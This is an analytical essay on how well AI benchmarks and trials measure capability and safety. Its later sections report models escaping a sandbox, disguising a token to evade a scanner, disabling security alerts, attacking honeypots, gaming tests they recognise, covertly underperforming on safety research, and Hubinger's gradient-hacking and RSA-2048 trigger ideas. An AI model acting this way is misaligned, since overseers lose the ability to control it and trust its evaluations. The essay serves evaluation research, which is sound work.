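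The number of models matters even when the rule is the same. With 4,395 models and 19 tasks, the strongest dimension in random data has a strength of only about 1.1, so Kearns could detect much weaker factors than Zhu could with 96 configurations. The choice of tasks also matters, because a collection that includes summaries, conversations and ethical questions gives models more ways to differ than one made up mostly of hard reasoning problems.

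The names of the factors are interpretations. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names based on the tasks most closely tied to each factor. One factor, which combined a mathematics test with a test of summaries, was named "precision and fidelity". That name is plausible, but someone else could choose a different one for the same tasks.

Kearns argues that even the general factor is misleading, because it mostly reflects the size of the models. He analyzed scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and larger models scored higher on it. He then built a statistical model in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, leveling off near 0% and 100%. The largest factor's share fell to 41%, and the next two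 had 36% and 14%.

However, Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curve without size, and the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. A more direct check supports a weaker version of his claim, that size explains part of the general factor but leaves a good deal unexplained. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the earlier formula, the 19 tasks were equivalent to about 1.5 uncorrelated tasks before this correction and 2.0 after it.

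The general factor could also be weakening as models specialise. Krakauer grouped models by period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models from 2023 to early 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But the later figure comes from only four models, and with so few models and benchmarks, even random scores would typically give the first component more than half of the variance. Zhu's 79.4%, from many more results in 2026, gives little sign that the general factor is weakening, though the benchmarks were different.

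### Putting every benchmark on one scale

If a single dimension accounts for most of the variance, it makes sense to publish each model's position on it. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, as Zhu notes.

The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

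1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program then estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and every slope is 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88%, so its ability is 2. Model B also scores 27% on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model C has a score only on the new benchmark, 73%, which gives it an ability of 4. Model C is therefore 4 units ahead of model A and would probably score about 98% on the old benchmark. Researchers can keep tracking progress in this way after a benchmark saturates, as long as enough models have scores on both the old benchmark and its replacement.

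However, the method treats an unusual mix of strengths as error. In the simplest version, where benchmarks have equal slopes and equal numbers of questions, a model's estimated ability depends only on its average score. Model B averages 57.5% on the two benchmarks. A model that scored 60% on the old benchmark and 55% on the new one would get the same estimate, although it would score twice as high as Model B on the new benchmark and much lower on the old one. If the new benchmark tests programming, a software company would want to know about this difference.

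Popularity ratings have the same drawback. In an example from Maimon and colleagues, two models had nearly equal Chatbot Arena ratings (1,322 and 1,316) but considerably different scores on the eight factors.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

The general factor is a problem for safety research because a model that scores better on a safety benchmark may be safer as a result of safety work, or may simply be better at tests. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, calculated a general capability score for dozens of models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

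A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, patients benefit whatever the cause. But a better score is then weak evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything, and the improvement would probably have come without separate safety research. It would be useful to compare models of similar general capability, only one of which had received the safety training.

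The 2024 results cover models that are now old, and later studies test the claim only indirectly. Maimon and colleagues found a separate factor for social and ethical judgement. Subject to the doubts about their count, this suggests that some safety-related tests measure something besides general ability. None of the tasks Kearns analysed assess safety, and he recommends extending the method to benchmarks that do. Zhu's two tests would suit this well, because they check whether a benchmark forms its own factor and whether a single general score is enough to predict it.

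### Why one factor doesn't mean one mechanism

These correlations can yield a statistical general factor, which summarizes the scores, even if a model has no central ability that it applies to everything. Krakauer separates this statistical factor from a causal one, a single capacity that produces the scores.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate without a general ability, just because the tests draw on some of the same skills. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each benchmark depended equally on a random 80 of them, any two benchmarks would share about 64 skills. Their scores would then correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8, which is practically the same as Zhu's 0.79.

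Scores on different benchmarks can also correlate because companies improve their data, training methods and computing power together, so newer models tend to be better at most things. If release date explained half of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores would correlate at 0.5.

Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variance in the leading factor. Removing the trend over time from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret, because the trend includes real improvement, and a general ability that grew over time would look much the same as many separate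 abilities that grew together.

More benchmarks of the same kind won't settle this. Kearns suggests intervening inside a model, for example by changing the circuits that researchers have linked to an ability and seeing which scores change. If switching off one circuit lowered a model's mathematics scores but not its translation scores, the two abilities would have at least partly separate causes, even if their scores correlated closely across models.

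### Testing abilities in combination

Most benchmarks try to test one ability at a time, but people's requests often need several. For example, a model asked whether Tokyo's yearly rainfall has risen or fallen over the past decade has to search the web and then analyse the figures. Testing every combination is impractical, because fifty abilities make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. With 100 prompts for each pair, a benchmark would need 122,500 prompts to cover the pairs alone.

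The rainfall question comes from *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, CrossEval, covers seven abilities and seven of the 21 possible pairs, with 100 prompts for each. Experts rated sample answers from 1 to 5, and a language model used those ratings as a guide to mark other answers. The 17 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, received 58 scores for combined abilities. Of these, 38 were lower than the model's scores on both separate abilities, and the other 20 fell between the two, closer to the weaker one.

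Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model's weakest ability limits its performance on combined tasks. But accumulated errors would also produce a combined score below both separate scores. A model that finds the right data 80% of the time and, independently, analyses data correctly 70% of the time should get 56% of combined tasks right. CrossEval's ratings aren't pass rates, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The combined prompts may also have been harder than the separate ones.

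Their follow-up experiment is more informative. They changed the instructions to improve one ability at a time, and improving the weaker ability helped much more than improving the stronger one. If errors accumulated, raising the 70% to 80% would add 8 points to the combined score, and raising the 80% to 90% would add 7. The larger difference they observed fits the weakest-link explanation better, though they describe the experiments as case studies.

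Longer chains of subproblems are harder still. Each of the 30 private problems in *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) joins two to thirteen subproblems, so that the final answer depends on all of them. For example, a constant in an integral might be the answer to a question that requires a web search. GPT-5.5, the best of three models, solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%, Wilson interval 27% to 61%).

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete eight independent steps 43% of the time, so a score of 43% would be unsurprising even if combining abilities caused no difficulty. Swayne deliberately used parts that models usually solve when given separately, and added more parts when models solved the whole problem. To measure the difficulty of combining the parts, a tester would need to run each one separately, multiply the success rates and compare the result with the score on the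 whole problem. Swayne doesn't report this comparison.

Other obstacles lowered the scores. Swayne padded some prompts with thousands of characters of irrelevant user preferences and replaced every word with a three-letter code, which the model had to translate back using a dictionary. Of the three models' 90 responses, 30 were correct, 20 were wrong, and 40 had no final answer that the scoring program could read. Claude Opus 4.7 refused all four of the longest encoded problems, and Swayne suspects that overcautious safeguards caused the refusals. Most of the failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could combine the abilities involved.

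Building Relay-Bench and running it on the three models cost $163.29, not counting the author's time, so testing a few combinations can be cheap. Choosing which combinations to test is harder. Zhong and colleagues picked common pairs from real users' requests, which is sensible for a general product. For safety, a rare combination may matter more. Few customers need a model that can both find a flaw in a bank's software and talk an employee into giving up a password, but a tester who measured the two abilities only separately could badly misjudge what a criminal could do with the model.

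## Checking scores against real work

A bank that buys a model for its high coding score wants to know whether its programmers will get more done. A score that predicts such results has predictive validity, and testing for this requires evidence from outside the benchmark. Researchers can have experts judge a model's work by professional standards, run trials that randomly assign who may use AI, or study records of what people produce once they start using it.

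### Asking experts to judge the work

In a real project, a bug fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each fix or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

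The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had adopted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect the reviewer's taste more than bad code. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept a model's fixes on 27% of tasks, its corrected rate is 27/68, or about 40%. If the same model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, its corrected rate is still about 20 percentage points below its test score.

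The corrected rate averaged 24 points below the test score, compared with a gap of 35 points before the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected fixes ignored the project's coding conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. But the review was lenient in one way, because maintainers excused missing tests that they would normally require.

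Experts can also judge work that no program could score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

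The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. The other had to find a way to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. When its early attempts failed, it made what the reviewer called "a huge leap" and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

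Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and nine of the eleven who answered that question were wrong. Such tests are worth running because even people who study AI for a living can misjudge which part of a job a model will fail at.

Two papers are a tiny sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A second run on one of the questions used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and failed in much the same way, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain the result.

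Expert review can show that a finished piece of work falls short of a professional standard, but not how much time it would save someone who used it as a first draft.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure how much time AI saves. Researchers choose at random who uses AI, or on which tasks, so any difference in the results must come from the AI or from luck. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI.

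Quartz (2026) reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer with it than without it. A survey of satisfied users would therefore have wrongly suggested that AI saved time. A benchmark might have done the same, since the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR later found signs that newer tools do speed developers up, but considered the evidence unreliable. Many developers had become reluctant to work without AI and kept some of their tasks out of the study. If they held back the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial would underestimate the benefit.

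Safety researchers have tested in trials whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) divided 153 novices into a group with language models and a group with only the internet. Both groups had little experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

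Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points worse with a language model to 7 points better, and a 7-point improvement would double the success rate. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on finishing the whole sequence, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

Novices gained far more when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds, since 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. On a long virology task, novices with a language model did no better than those without one, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.58.

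The two studies differ in more than the setting, so they don't prove that laboratory work is the reason the benefit disappears. That explanation is plausible, though, because a chatbot can name the right reagent but can't see that someone's cells are dying. Anyone setting a danger threshold would draw quite different conclusions from the two results.

Sometimes the difficulty is in how people and models interact. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Working alone, the three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. A medical exam score would have predicted the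 models' results alone much better than the results of the people using them.

A trial is the best evidence that AI caused a difference, but the result applies to the particular people and tools studied. For example, sixteen programmers who know their projects very well have less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer would.

### Records of what people produce

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft's internal records and public data showed when each developer first used an AI tool. The researchers compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

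The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting all of them.

| Output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
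| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a step and the human effort at that step, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra effort.

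With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, that elasticity gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is the output of the step, X is the supply of code and H is human effort. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Tripling the code raises Y by about 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The full model links several such steps.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

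Field data covers far more people than a trial, doing work they chose themselves, but nobody assigned the tools at random. A developer may try a new agent just as she starts a big project, and the project would then explain some of the extra code. Matching on earlier activity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also leaves out companies' internal software, and Quartz notes that code written today may not ship for months, so some of the gap could close later.

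Data from a whole market is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. These findings don't measure how well a model does the work. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

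Some designers have tried to narrow the gap by making the benchmark more like a job. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client from a price list. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

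*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top GDPval score in February 2026 at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Newer models have probably passed it, but many recent results come from GDPval-AA, an unofficial version that has used an AI judge to compare models with each other. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for Claude Opus 5 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, but that rating doesn't translate into a share of wins against professionals.

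*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects that clients paid for, including animations, product designs and architectural drawings. Most came from freelancers on Upwork. The projects took people 29 hours on average and cost $143,991 in total. Human evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

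The best rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for 41.3% is about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the lead.

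Better elicitation explains part of the rise. The first models had one hour per project and little suitable software, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work. But Claude Opus 4.8 had most of the same advantages in July and scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's rate, so the model matters a good deal too. (Fable 5 also had a larger budget, because it costs more to run.)

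The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge had matched their average on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this.

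Both benchmarks leave out a lot of ordinary work. The model gets complete instructions and never has to ask what the client meant. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve talking to people, projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and back-end programming, which is hard to assess in a web browser. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a rate of 41% doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work.

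### Where the gap comes from

A benchmark can overstate a model's usefulness because it doesn't measure some qualities that matter. Tests for bug fixes, for example, don't check whether the code is readable. Better scoring can reveal what is missing, and developers can then train for it. Better models will probably remove this cause of overstatement faster than the others.

People may also use a good model badly. To check for this, evaluators can compare how the model performs alone with how people perform when using it, as the Oxford researchers did. A more capable model might make up for a vague description of symptoms by asking better questions, but a higher exam score is no evidence that it does.

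Missing context is harder to study. An employee preparing the medical equipment quote might find three price lists, only one of them current, and remember that this client once complained about delivery charges. GDPval gives the model the right list. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, deliberately adds irrelevant files, and its top score in February 2026 was 30%. However, its designers also made the tasks harder for models in other ways, so the irrelevant files may not be the main reason for the low score.

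The remaining cause lies outside the model's task. Suppose a software change takes ten days, with two for writing the code and eight for review, approval and release. A model that wrote perfect code instantly would shorten this to eight days. Improving its coding score could not shorten it further, although a model that also reviewed code might.

### Whether the trials are out of date

Much of this evidence is old enough that it may understate what current models can do. The developers in METR's study used tools from early 2025, the novice biologists used models from mid-2025, and the newest model in the maintainers' review was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year, and it can take almost that long to recruit volunteers, run a trial and publish it. Trials may also understate current abilities if participants are new to the tools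 or models get too few attempts.

I find no equally good reason to assume that the gap itself has closed.

The GitHub study runs into 2026 and covers several generations of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so the percentage gain in releases was more than a quarter of the gain in commits. For all the tools together, the gains were 180% and 30%, a ratio of one sixth. The newer tools increased the number of releases, but they increased commits by proportionally more.

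Testers can keep the evidence more up to date by repeating a small study with each new model. Four maintainers could review a new model's fixes much faster than METR could run another developer trial, and the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes would still be the baseline. Trials are harder to repeat because they need people who are willing to work without AI.

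## What a set of tests can and cannot rule out

A bank choosing a coding model mostly cares about what the model can do, but a safety team often has to decide what a model can't or won't do. Test results are much weaker evidence for that second kind of conclusion.

A fair success shows that a model can do a task. A failure may only reflect a poor harness, as some did on ARC-AGI-3, or an impossible task, or the model may have held back. A success in a hacking test can also mislead if the model memorised the solution or cheated, but testers can check for this by reading the log and repeating the attack on a new server. Failures are harder to check because there is always another prompt or tool the testers haven't tried.

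Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and a capable model would succeed in 40% of attempts with the tester's weak set-up. By Bayes' rule, one failure lowers the tester's estimate only to 37.5%, while one genuine success raises it to 100%. If a capable model would succeed 95% of the time with a better set-up, one failure would lower the estimate from 50% to about 5%.

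### Decisions that depend on ruling something out

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level, though it did not claim that Astra had. Early results were strong enough that OpenAI didn't want to act as if Astra had fallen short, so it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

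More testing settled the question within a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. Whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" systems is still a matter of judgement.

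Reaching the opposite conclusion would have been harder, because OpenAI would have needed skilled people with good tools to try and fail many times. Anthropic has to make that kind of case for chemical and biological weapons. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons (its CB-1 threshold) but not novel ones (CB-2).

The wording of a threshold affects how easily a company can rule out that a model has crossed it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model meets it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but under the new wording, a serious weakness at any one stage is a reason to say the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

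Excerpts in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* show that the evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 was mixed. Thirty-two participants used the model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths, and 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel a small variation was.

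thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic would make its decisions easier to check if it answered this before running the tests. Otherwise a series of models could each be slightly better than the last, and each increase could look too small to matter. *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may describe the uncertainty more honestly, but it gives outsiders less to check.

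### What zero failures show

Tests of conduct often end with no failures at all. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance that it behaves well in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Cases in a million uses |
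|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a problem occurred in one of every 10,000 uses, a thousand tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million uses.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the tests are independent and that the scoring program detects every failure. If the thousand tests are ten variants of each of 100 scenarios, and the model always treats the variants alike, they count as only 100 tests and the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the tests are independent but the scoring program detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

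The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 2% of real sessions last more than a day, and the model misbehaves in a tenth of those but never in shorter ones. It would then misbehave in 2,000 of every million sessions, and no number of one-hour tests would reveal it.

OpenAI reports a zero of this kind for Astra. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led agents to attack Hugging Face and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If Astra had the same rate as Sol, the chance of seeing no attempts in even ten tests would be about 1 in 3,700, so the improvement is almost certainly real under these conditions. We can't tell how low Astra's own rate is without the number of tests, which isn't in the text of the announcement. If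 there were fifty, the rate could still be nearly 6%.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

Testers can only look for behaviour they have thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. It had gone through the company's usual tests before limited internal use, during which it did things those tests had not covered.

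In one case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

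In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

Earlier models usually stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so their good records may have been partly due to a lack of persistence. A more persistent model wouldn't have that protection. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, which short tests can't detect.

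Anyone could write a test for either incident now, but a tester probably could not have listed every such incident beforehand. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts as well, turning them off.

OpenAI concedes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and argues for combining tests with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause. It paused the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of these missed actions was a command that would have shut down every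 process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but a few weeks of limited use can't rule out rare failures.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of the right behaviour can still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first noticed unprompted signs of this in 1% or 2% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses. In later work with OpenAI, the share rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental model's training. Some of that model's reasoning discussed what the scoring might reward, and the model regularly searched its files for the grading program.

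The share also rose during a short safety training run, even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Hobbhahn therefore expects the same problem at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones.

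More recent figures use different measures. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found test awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from a judge's reading of the models' internal activity and count only cases where awareness seemed to influence a choice. The earlier 20.6% figure counts what a model wrote in its reasoning, so comparing it with the 43% doesn't show that awareness doubled. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue that such claims need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

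Test awareness distorts tests of ability less than tests of conduct. Knowing that a maths problem is a test doesn't help a model solve it, but a test of conduct is supposed to show what the model does when it believes the situation is real. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of real tasks but in only 5% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 6%, though its behaviour in real use is no better.

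There is some evidence that some models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. Covert misbehaviour became more common when Apollo removed passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when it inserted them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment.

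Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae reports that the gaps were 10 to 37 percentage points and that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases but only 5% to 23% of real ones.

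The test measured whether agents respected warnings. Models that guessed this succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In a follow-up, telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen's result is compatible with peralice's, since the line about agent behaviour also hinted at what the test was measuring. Their test cases match real ones only approximately, though.

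Testers can't correct a score using only the percentage of tests a model recognises. They also need to know how recognition changes the behaviour they are measuring, and cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this.

### When a model underperforms

Tests of ability are vulnerable in a different way, because a model can perform below its ability. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a disclosure from OpenAI, whose researchers noticed that Astra, when working on AI safety, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described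 as capabilities work.

An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poorly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag those sessions.

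The motive matters a good deal for judging how dangerous Astra is, but not for interpreting the score. A tester who had used only the safety version would have underestimated what the model could do. Tests for weapons-related abilities could easily have the same problem, because their tasks are suspicious by design. A matched harmless task would help reveal the problem, but only if the model didn't hold back on that task too.

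### Hubinger's conditions for trust

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sets out what testers have to assume to rely on a result. He separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. The assumptions depend on whether the testers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the task before testing it.

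| Method | What testers do | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Give the model the tasks as it is | It isn't gaming the test |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward the model for succeeding at the task | It doesn't avoid the rewarded behaviour during training ("exploration hacking") |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Train on worked examples drawn at random from the same set as the test | It can't manipulate how training changes it ("gradient hacking") |

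Most tests use no fine-tuning, and Hubinger doesn't think such tests will stay reliable for advanced models. A model could treat everything as a test until it sees evidence that testers can't fake. His example is RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factorised. Its factors are easy to check but extremely hard to find, so a model that misbehaved only after seeing them would pass every test without fine-tuning that its developers could build.

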